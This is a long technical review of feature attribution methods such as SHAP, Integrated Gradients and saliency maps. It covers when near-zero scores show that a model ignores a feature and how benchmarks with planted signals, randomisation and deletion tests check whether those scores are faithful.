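If we hold x₁ fixed and average both sides over x₂, the left side becomes b(x₁), by definition, and the right side becomes a constant minus b(x₁). So 2b(x₁) is a constant. Therefore b doesn't vary with x₁, and neither does f. The averaging step is valid only if the equation holds for every combination of x₁ and x₂. On the wheel, the equation fails at the four corners, where horizontal position scores 2 or −2. For more than two features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues need a much longer argument, which uses Lie algebras.

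An analyst can sample the extended support by shuffling every column of the data table separately, which keeps each feature's distribution but removes the dependence between features. The analyst then runs SHAP on the shuffled table and averages each feature's absolute scores. On the wheel, a quarter of the shuffled rows fall in the corners on average, so the average absolute score of horizontal position rises from 0 to 0.5. The procedure resembles permutation importance, but it shuffles all the columns instead of one and doesn't use the recorded outcomes.

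Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem deals with small ones. Suppose the model has d features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function g that ignores the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon$$

With 10 features and an average score of 0.0001, the mean squared difference is below 0.01, so the typical difference is at most 0.1, which is a useful guarantee. With 30 features and an average score of 0.001, the bound is 0.9, which is useless because a function that always returns 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. For 30 features, the theorem is informative only if the average score is below about 0.0003, and many analysts would dismiss a feature with a much higher score.

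The guarantee is also limited to the shuffled data. Shuffling may make some real combinations of input values much rarer, and the error may be concentrated on those combinations. If shuffling makes real combinations up to 100 times rarer, the mean squared error on the real data could be up to 100 times the bound.

A third theorem covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP values, which fits a weighted regression to a sample of feature subsets. Nobody has proved a general bound on how close its estimates come to the true values, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove their guarantee for KernelSHAP directly. The bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η measures how far the computed average is from the value that KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. They cite earlier work that found this error to be small in theory and in practice.

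The theorems justify discarding a feature that scores zero on the shuffled data, but a feature with a large score may also be unnecessary. Suppose a model uses temperature in Celsius and ignores a second column with the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The Celsius column gets a large score on the shuffled data, even though its values could be calculated from the Fahrenheit column in the real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make the common practice of removing features with SHAP safer, but they don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this because better methods exist. They also note that scientists tend to be careful about removing features and mostly use average scores to pick features for closer study, as in one wastewater treatment project that examined the top 4 of 32.

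### Why the two results do not conflict

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores can be worthless for learning how a model behaves, while the shuffling theorems show that zeros can prove that the model ignores a feature. These results are compatible because they assume different amounts of evidence. When only the scores at one input are known, adjusting the model's behaviour elsewhere can produce almost any score at that input. This is no longer possible once the scores are known to be zero at every combination of feature values.

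For example, in the second blood pressure model, which rises from −1 to 1, blood pressure scores −0.5 at the 15th percentile, zero at the 20th and 0.5 at the 25th. The average absolute score for blood pressure over all patients is 0.1. Scores across the whole range therefore show that the model depends on blood pressure, which the single zero does not show.

The two results also differ in scope. Bilodeau and colleagues study how the model behaves near one person's input, for instance whether a slightly higher income would help this applicant, while the shuffling theorems concern the model as a whole. Even after shuffling, a small average score is weak evidence that income made no difference for a particular applicant.

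How much has to be zero depends on what is already known about the model:

| What is known about the model | Interventional SHAP values of zero that prove it ignores the feature |
|---|---|
| It is linear | One, at a value other than the feature's average |
| It adds up a separate function of each feature | One at each value the feature takes in the data |
| Nothing | One at every combination of the features' values, including combinations absent from the data |

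The second row follows from the formula for such models. In these models, a feature's score depends only on that feature's value, so the combinations outside the data support don't matter and shuffling is unnecessary.

### Are the worst cases rare?

The impossibility theorem concerns the most misleading model in a large class. Nobody trains a network to make its output rise and fall around one patient while keeping the average fixed, so a test that fails on such a model might still work well on the models people use.

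Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with experiments on ordinary trained models, which nobody built to mislead. They plot ROC curves, which show a test's sensitivity against its false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal line that guessing produces. But the experiments tested particular questions about a model's behaviour near an input. A method could do badly on those and still be useful for finding features that the model ignores altogether.

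So the objection somewhat weakens the claim that attribution scores are always useless, but it gives much less support to a proof that a model ignores a feature. Anyone attempting that proof has to rule out the unusual models too, or give a reason why this model isn't one of them.

### When one explanation carries information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by how much it narrows down the possible models. The method starts with a class of models known to contain the real one, such as all decision trees, and keeps those that make the observed prediction for the case at hand. It then removes every model that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if, on some sample of other cases, the remaining models can no longer produce all the patterns of predictions that were possible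 before this last step. If they can still produce all those patterns on almost every sample, the explanation has added no information about the model's predictions.

For a linear model, the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function, so the gradient is highly informative. If the function can also have tiny wiggles, too small to matter for any prediction, its slope at a single point could be almost anything, and the gradient is uninformative. The gradient becomes informative again if both its size and how fast it can change between points have known limits.

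A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and returns a constant in each, so its gradient is zero at almost every input, whichever features it uses. A zero gradient for a feature therefore doesn't show that the tree ignores it. The zero only rules out trees with a boundary running exactly through that input, and the remaining trees could make any pattern of predictions on other cases.

SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses much more of the model than a gradient does. With continuous features, a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with that person. Almost nobody else in the data shares such a value. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each of the other people in a tiny region and give them any predictions without changing the first person's scores.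 The same holds for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, although SHAP describes the parts of such models exactly.

SHAP is informative, however, for trees of any fixed maximum depth, provided that the data can occur throughout the input space. For example, a tree of depth 3 has at most eight boxes and so at most eight different outputs. Once the known predictions account for all eight, the tree can vary little elsewhere, and the SHAP values rule out some possibilities.

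However, Günther and colleagues stress that being informative is a weak standard. It requires only that the explanation rule something out. In a tree built from just two yes/no questions, an input that the tree uses can score zero because its contributions cancel. Although SHAP is informative about trees that small, a single zero still doesn't prove that the tree ignores the input.

Günther and colleagues prove that if SHAP or gradient explanations are uninformative for a class at one input, they remain so for any finite number of inputs. This is compatible with the KernelSHAP guarantee, which also relies on a finite sample. Günther and colleagues ask which models can be excluded with certainty, and a complex model can always behave strangely between the tested points. The KernelSHAP guarantee tolerates such behaviour in small gaps because it limits only the average error, and its term η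 accounts for what the sample may have missed. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their framework to conclusions that hold with high probability.

### Changing the input and querying the model

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses an input is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this once the question is precise, and found that repeated model evaluations can outperform more complex attribution methods. On the Ferris wheel, two queries are enough. With the height fixed at the middle, moving the gondola from left to right changes the output from −1 to 1. Both positions are real, so the change does not come from testing the model on impossible data.

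A changed output settles the matter. If nothing changes, the strength of the evidence depends on the number and choice of comparisons. Suppose a random change to the input alters the output in a share p of cases. Then n independent comparisons all miss the dependence with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one change in a thousand makes a difference, about 2,300 comparisons give a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. If only one in ten thousand does, it takes about 23,000. A small model on a table of patient records can run that many in seconds, but the test can be expensive if each query to a large model is billed, especially when the analyst repeats it for hundreds of inputs.

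By the same formula, if 3,000 random comparisons show no change in the output, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand random changes to the input would alter it. A SHAP value near zero does not give such a bound.

Direct queries can also measure the error that the shuffling theorem only bounds. Each query replaces the feature's value in a shuffled row with another value drawn from its column, and the change in output is recorded. Half the average squared change over many rows estimates the smallest mean squared error that any substitute ignoring the feature could achieve on the shuffled data. This estimate has no factor of d², so it remains useful for a model with 30 features. SHAP on shuffled data also requires many queries, so it doesn't obviously take less computation if the only question is whether a feature can be discarded.

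Complete certainty is possible only in special cases. A computer can check all of the about one million combinations of 20 yes/no inputs, but not the 10³⁰ combinations of 30 inputs with ten values each. A known limit on how fast the output can change also limits how much it can vary between tested values. If a year of age can change a predicted risk by at most 0.02, testing every five years can miss a rise or dip of at most 0.05. But this covers age for only one person, and the other inputs can still have far too many combinations to test. If a decision tree never splits on a feature, or a linear model gives it a coefficient of zero, reading the model is enough to prove that it ignores the feature.

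The choice of comparisons matters as much as their number. Changing a four-year-old's age to 60 while keeping the child's height and weight describes no real patient. If the output changes, the model uses age in the strict sense, but this may not affect any real prediction. Testing only plausible changes avoids this problem but supports a narrower conclusion. Testing small changes to one applicant's income doesn't show what would happen if the income doubled.

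### Explanation cards

People who receive an explanation often can't run such tests, because a bank or hospital supplier controls the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider run the tests and report the results alongside the scores. An explanation card states how stable an explanation is, where it applies, and which conclusions a reader may draw from it.

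Their main SHAP example is a model that predicts chronic heart disease. For a patient aged 43, age has a SHAP value of −0.22. A doctor can't safely conclude from this that similar patients have similar scores, or that if a 53-year-old's score is zero, this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but when the researchers raise one patient's age and keep everything else fixed, the predicted risk goes down. The scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, which a plot of the age scores doesn't show.

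The card therefore adds the results of direct queries. The provider takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, marks the region that contains them, and plots the SHAP values for age there. For every data point in the region, the provider varies the age, records how much the prediction changes, and draws two dotted lines for the largest and smallest changes. The plot is a fair guide to how the model responds to age in that region if the lines are close together, but the card includes a warning to the doctor not to read it that way if they are far apart.

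When a score is near zero, these lines are more useful than the score itself. If both stay near zero, the model hardly responds to age among the patients tested. If they are far apart, age affects at least some of those predictions, whatever its score.

Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values become informative if the provider guarantees that they vary little within a region, the permitted variation is small enough, and people fall within the region. This is partly because the scores and the average output add up to the prediction. If each of ten scores can move by at most 0.01, the prediction can move by at most 0.1, so no change to age within the region can alter the predicted risk by more than that. This limit comes from the stability of the scores and would hold whether age's score were zero or large.

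A second card advises a rejected loan applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It also explicitly states that housing and other loans do not influence the prediction. The model is a decision tree trained on German credit data, so the provider can check this claim by following its branches. The card limits its advice to applicants who keep their savings above 100 marks and don't open a checking account, and warns that a change in job or number of dependants could alter the decision.

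## How are attribution methods tested against a known answer?

Attribution methods are difficult to test on natural data because nobody knows which features the model uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, illustrate this with a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The centre sees far more cancer and prints a small timestamp on its images, so the timestamp predicts the diagnosis. The network may rely on the timestamp, on the tumours or on both. If an attribution method gives the timestamp a score near zero, either the network ignores the timestamp or the method has failed to detect that the network uses it, and an engineer can't tell which.

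A test should show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. A radiologist's opinion of the scores can't show this, because agreement with human judgement only makes an explanation plausible. If the network relies on the timestamp, a faithful map highlights the corner of the image, and the radiologist would call it wrong. The same ambiguity affects text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, reports that methods which do well on other tests often miss the words that people mark as evidence. The methods may be at fault, or the models may rely on different words than people do.

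A better test needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features matter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes knowing which features determine the outcome in the data from knowing which features influence the model's prediction. Attribution scores describe the model, so only the second kind of knowledge can show that a score is wrong.

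### Randomising the model

Some tests don't need ground truth. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that explains what a network has learned should give it different scores from a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks' predictions matched those labels for more than 95% of the training images, which is possible only by memorising the training data.

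The gradient maps and the GradCAM maps changed substantially. GradCAM scores regions of an image from the activity in a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't depend on any model. A low score from such a method may mean only that the image has no edge at that spot.

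Randomisation scrambled the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, but the outline of a bird in one photograph stayed visible. This is partly because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so against a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero, whatever the network does. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, so most of the zeros on their maps would be the same for a network trained on random labels.

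Passing a sanity check shows only that a method's scores depend on the model's weights, not that its low scores are right. Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested methods on images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

### Deleting features

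Another test deletes the highest-scoring features, for instance by painting over those pixels, and measures how much the prediction changes. The test can also delete the lowest-scoring features, which should barely change the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues point out that deletion misjudges attributions for a model that computes an OR of two active inputs, such as the alarm with two smoke detectors. Removing either detector alone doesn't change the output, so a method that rightly gives each one half the credit is marked down for the first one removed, while a method that gave that detector a score of zero would look correct.

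Deletion also creates inputs unlike any that the network has seen. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deleted 90% of the pixels at random from the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The accuracy of a network trained on the intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. The lost information therefore accounts for at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points, and the rest of the fall came from showing the network images unlike those it was trained on.

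Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

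Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on 18 ways of scoring pixels, training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute scores for many noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores and VarGrad takes their variance.

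Retraining creates another problem because the new network can use features that the old one ignored. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. A faithful method gives the first a high score and the second zero. After the test removes the first feature, the retrained model does just as well using the second, so the faithful method gets a poor result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone, so they delete different proportions and look for a sudden drop. A drop shows that features were redundant, but not which of them the original model used. ROAR measures whether a retrained model can do without a feature, and sometimes it can even when the existing model depends heavily on that feature.

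*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the deleted pixels. For example, if a method deletes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole still shows the bird's shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is biased by the blurriness of the maps it compares.

### Forcing a model to use a planted signal

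Zhou and colleagues obtained ground truth by changing the data so that a network could not succeed without a particular signal. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original photographs then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are completely random, so the bound is 50%.

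Next they altered the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in one class and none in the other. The other alterations were blurring, pixel noise and changes in brightness or hue. Each alteration affected only part of the image, which they call the alteration's effective region.

If a network's expected accuracy exceeds the bound, it must be using the alteration, because nothing else in the image could raise its accuracy that high. On a small test set, luck can push the measured accuracy above the bound, but only slightly. With 200 test images and a bound of 50%, the chance of getting at least 95% right by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

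They trained 100 ResNet-34 image classifiers in this way, each on a random pair of similar species and a random type of alteration. Of these, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on the test images. For these networks, the researchers computed the share of the total absolute attribution that fell inside the effective region F, where sᵢ is the score of pixel i:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i}|s_i|}$$

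The share of attribution that falls inside the region should be close to 100%, however large the region is. None of the five methods achieved this consistently, and all did better on some alterations than on others. They tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence. The best method, SHAP, put 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would have put 40%. The other 31% went to pixels that carried no information about the label, so an average pixel inside the region scored only about three times as much as one outside.

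Some of that 31% may be correct, because even a highly accurate network can respond slightly to irrelevant pixels without changing its answer. But a factor of three is a small margin for dismissing a region based on its low scores.

As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must rely more on the alteration, so attribution to the alteration should rise too. It did so consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. When the researchers made the alterations fainter, SHAP gave less attribution to the fainter watermarks, and the other methods showed no consistent trend. A low score is therefore least reassuring for faint signals, which are the ones people most need help to find.

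The last experiment raised r above 0.5, so that the birds themselves became informative again. The Shapley value then says how to divide the credit. Write a(·) for the classifier's accuracy when only certain parts of the image are available, M for the altered part and O for the original part. The alteration's Shapley value is

$$v(M)=\tfrac12\big[a(M)-a(\varnothing)+a(M\cup O)-a(O)\big]$$

For a perfect classifier, a(M) and a(M∪O) are both 1, guessing gives a(∅) = 0.5, and a(O) is at most r. So v(M) is at least ½(1.5 − r). The values of the two parts add up to 0.5, the gain over guessing, so the alteration's share of the attribution should be at least 1.5 − r, or 80% when r = 0.7. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as they should, and the gradient followed the predicted range for images with the watermark. Many of the other results did not fit the predictions, even for SHAP, which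 is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

Zhou and colleagues ran a test on text of attention weights, which set how much each position contributes to the network's summary of the text. They took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned labels at random, and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. A reader who took low attention as a sign of irrelevance would have dismissed the only words that carried information about the label.

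One possible reason is that a recurrent layer mixes information from neighbouring words into each position before the attention step, so the network can get the article from the position next to it. Retraining also changed the pattern. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of each review were informative, the first network attended almost exclusively to those articles, but ten more training runs did not reproduce this.

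Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen attribution method before analysing a real model, by training models that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

### When the network ignores the planted signal

Many benchmarks plant a signal in the data without forcing the network to use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images while using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that used the design of the data as its answer key would wrongly count a near-zero score for the central objects as an error.

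Zhou and colleagues found the same flaw in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the label. A network trained on those images could do well using only the background or only the animal, so nobody could say in advance which should score low. The benchmark's designers nevertheless held that a correct attribution should focus on the background.

Randomising the labels fixes this for the region as a whole, but not for each pixel in it. A network may recognise a watermark by a single letter, in which case the other letters should get low scores. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) face a similar limit in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. They placed geometric shapes on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class, and their networks reached about 99% accuracy. The networks must therefore be using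 the shapes, but they could be identifying squares by their corners alone.

To know the answer for every pixel, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand. Its task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels among several coloured patches. For each target colour, with red, green and blue values R, G and B, it computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

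where I_R(r) is 1 if r equals R and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms work the same way. All three values must match for C to be 1. The network then counts the matching pixels. Every pixel in a patch matters, all of them equally, and the background doesn't matter at all. The whole network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, so it is comparable in scale to a small trained one.

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. The result for LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, depended on how the researchers divided the image into segments. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed with a dark grey baseline that matched the images' background. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the background pixels then equal their baseline and so score zero. Nobody knows the correct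 baseline for a real photograph.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. In their view, a method that fails this test is not reliable in general, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere.

They also used the network to check deletion tests. They added a component that reacts erratically to unfamiliar colours, much as trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. This lowered the correlation between the deletion test's ranking of methods and the ground-truth ranking from 0.61 to 0.47. For the insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02. These results support Hooker and colleagues' concern in a setting where the right answer is known.

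### A known function of the climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, chose the formula behind the data and let a network learn it. The inputs are sea surface temperatures at 458 points around the globe, measured as deviations from normal, and the output stands for a regional climate variable:

$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458})$$

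Each Cᵢ is a line with several bends, and it equals zero at the normal temperature. Point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) when normal temperatures are the baseline. The researchers generated a million samples and trained a network that explained just over 99% of the variance in the output.

Integrated Gradients, the gradient times the input, removing one input at a time, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of almost zero. These two methods measure how sensitive the output is to a point, not how much the point contributed. If a point is one unit colder than normal and its line has a slope of 2 throughout, it contributes −2, but its gradient is +2.

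The correlation of 0.8 reflects errors in the network as well as in the attribution methods, because the network only approximates F. Neighbouring points have similar temperatures, so a network can shift some weight from one point to the next without losing much accuracy. This effect can be large, as a linear regression trained on the same data shows. For a linear model with this baseline, the gradient times the input gives each feature's contribution exactly, yet these contributions had a correlation of only about 0.55 with the true ones. The whole shortfall came from the model, which explained just 65% of the variance. A feature that matters in the climate can therefore get a low score because it contributes little to the model's prediction.

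Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this gap by measuring the ground truth on the trained model itself. They build artificial images, tables and time series from parts that they can remove cleanly, and define the importance of part j of an input x as

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\text{ without part } j)$$

Nine widely used attribution methods reportedly showed significant limitations when tested. Removing parts of an input cleanly matters because it keeps the altered input similar to the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes it a condition of faithfulness that the model's training covered the altered inputs. But the known answer here comes from removing one part at a time, so SHAP's score of one half for each smoke detector would count as a mistake.

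### Signals that the user does not suspect

In all of these tests, the researchers know where to look, but an engineer who inspects a real model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the engineer's situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

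To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the signal's class. They treated the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class. They then compared each attribution map with a map that highlighted only the signal, using a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The average similarities for the tag on hand X-rays were as follows.

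| Method | Network relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. This is consistent with the guarantee that Integrated Gradients gives an unused feature a score of zero, because a normal network in this experiment may still respond to the tag a little, as long as the tag rarely changes its answer. But the results show that the maps barely distinguish a decisive signal from a minor one.

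All the methods had difficulty revealing the model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A low score for the background would have falsely reassured them that the model wasn't using it.

If the engineer doesn't suspect the tag, she may inspect only images without it, where no pixel can receive the tag's score. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that normal and tag-reliant networks produced for images without the tag. They conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their results support this less clearly, because the maps did differ. For three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39. But the engineer would have only one network, with no normal one to compare it with.

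In one study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 among participants who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible signals. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty classifiers. The median was 2 only among participants who had been warned and who used TCAV, which tests for concepts named in advance.

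### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness rank the same two explanations differently. Partly because of such disagreements, researchers have also begun to test the measures themselves. Some measures give good scores to uninformative maps. Domeniconi and colleagues made a map that gives every pixel 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It scored as well as real attribution maps on Average Drop, a popular measure of how much confidence a network loses when given only the highlighted parts of an image. Another measure, Complexity, gives its best score to a map of zeros.

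Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, start from the idea that a good explanation should let someone rebuild the model's predictions. For SHAP, they plot each feature's scores against its values and average the scores within 20 bins, which gives one curve per feature. To predict a new case, they read each curve at the case's value for that feature, add the readings and adjust for the average level. They then measure how much of the variance in the model's output this sum reproduces on unseen data (its R²).

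On 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP reached an average R² of 0.80, accumulated local effects 0.71, partial dependence curves 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When the researchers shuffled the values within each SHAP curve, its R² fell to −0.42, which is worse than always predicting the average. The ranking depends on whether the features are related. The researchers prove that partial dependence curves give the best possible sum when features are independent. SHAP did slightly worse than those curves on all five artificial datasets with independent features, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features depend on each other.

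A sum of curves can't represent interactions. If all the partial dependence curves are flat, as they can be when a model multiplies two inputs, the R² is zero. When the R² is low, flat curves are therefore not good evidence that features are unused. A high R² doesn't guarantee that the curves capture every feature the model uses, because leaving out the rare allergy from the earlier example would lower the R² by less than 0.01 in a model whose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2.

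Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six measures rated the intact version better. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and faithfulness correlation, the best of the established measures, did so 98% of the time. Infidelity, which checks attribution scores against small changes in the input, usually rated the curves with shuffled values better. Complexity and sparseness, which both reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, rated the intact version better only about a third of the time. Random noise tends to inflate a few attribution scores and make the rest look small, so the explanation with the most near-zero scores may be the noisier one.

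### Language models

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test for text classifiers that Bastings and colleagues proposed in 2021. They plant a word that gives away the label, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that Bastings's team found a method's success depends on the task, the planted signal and the dataset.

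Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored features inside a language model instead of words in its input. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, into thousands of features. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and applied SHAP and other attribution methods to the probe.

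Researchers created a test with a known answer by either adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only emotional word. They then checked whether features whose activity had changed scored higher than features chosen at random. The changed features scored higher in 79% of comparisons after additions, but in only 52% after deletions, which is barely better than chance. One plausible reason is that deleting a word switches off its features, and a feature that is off is usually close to the baseline, so SHAP gives it little credit.

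Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". With the more complex of their two probes, the correlations between the scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. But across the 116 features tested, the correlation between SHAP scores and the size of the measured effects was below 0.3. So if two methods both give a feature a low score, their agreement doesn't confirm that the score is right. The low correlation with the measured effects is harder to interpret, because the scores explain the probe while the effects come from GPT-2. A low SHAP score could correctly show that the probe hardly uses a feature, even if GPT-2 depends on it.

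## Do inputs that a model never learned to use get low scores?

Inputs that a model never learned to use can get high scores, sometimes higher than inputs it did learn to use. So a low score is evidence that the model failed to learn a relationship only if the method would have given a higher score for a model that had learned it.

Earlier tests with inserted watermarks mostly checked whether a method finds a signal that the network relies on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, also tested the same watermark when it carried no information about the label and when the network was trained without it.

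### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark in images used to train a network to tell horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so they concluded that LRP had exposed the network's reliance on it. But LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

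To find out, Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, they put a light, translucent logo near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so that it predicted the class. In the second, they put the logo on half the pictures in each class, so that it did not predict the class. The third had no logos. For each version, they trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data.

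The table shows how well the networks distinguished dogs from cats, measured by AUROC. This is the percent chance that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
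| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The performance of the networks in the top row dropped from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that they relied on it. The networks in the middle row did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then computed attribution maps for every test photograph, with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (an approximation of SHAP that uses gradients) and Deconvolution (a version of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network). For each map they calculated the relative importance of the watermark, which is the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermark W divided by the average over all D pixels of the image:

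$$\text{relative importance}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|s_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels score no higher than the average pixel. The next table gives the values for images with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Trained with watermarks mostly on dogs | Trained with watermarks on half of each class | Trained without watermarks |
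|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP (ε variant) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP (αβ variant) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels had values between about 1.0 and 1.2. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark 1.7. Under all five methods, the watermark scored highest in the networks trained without one.

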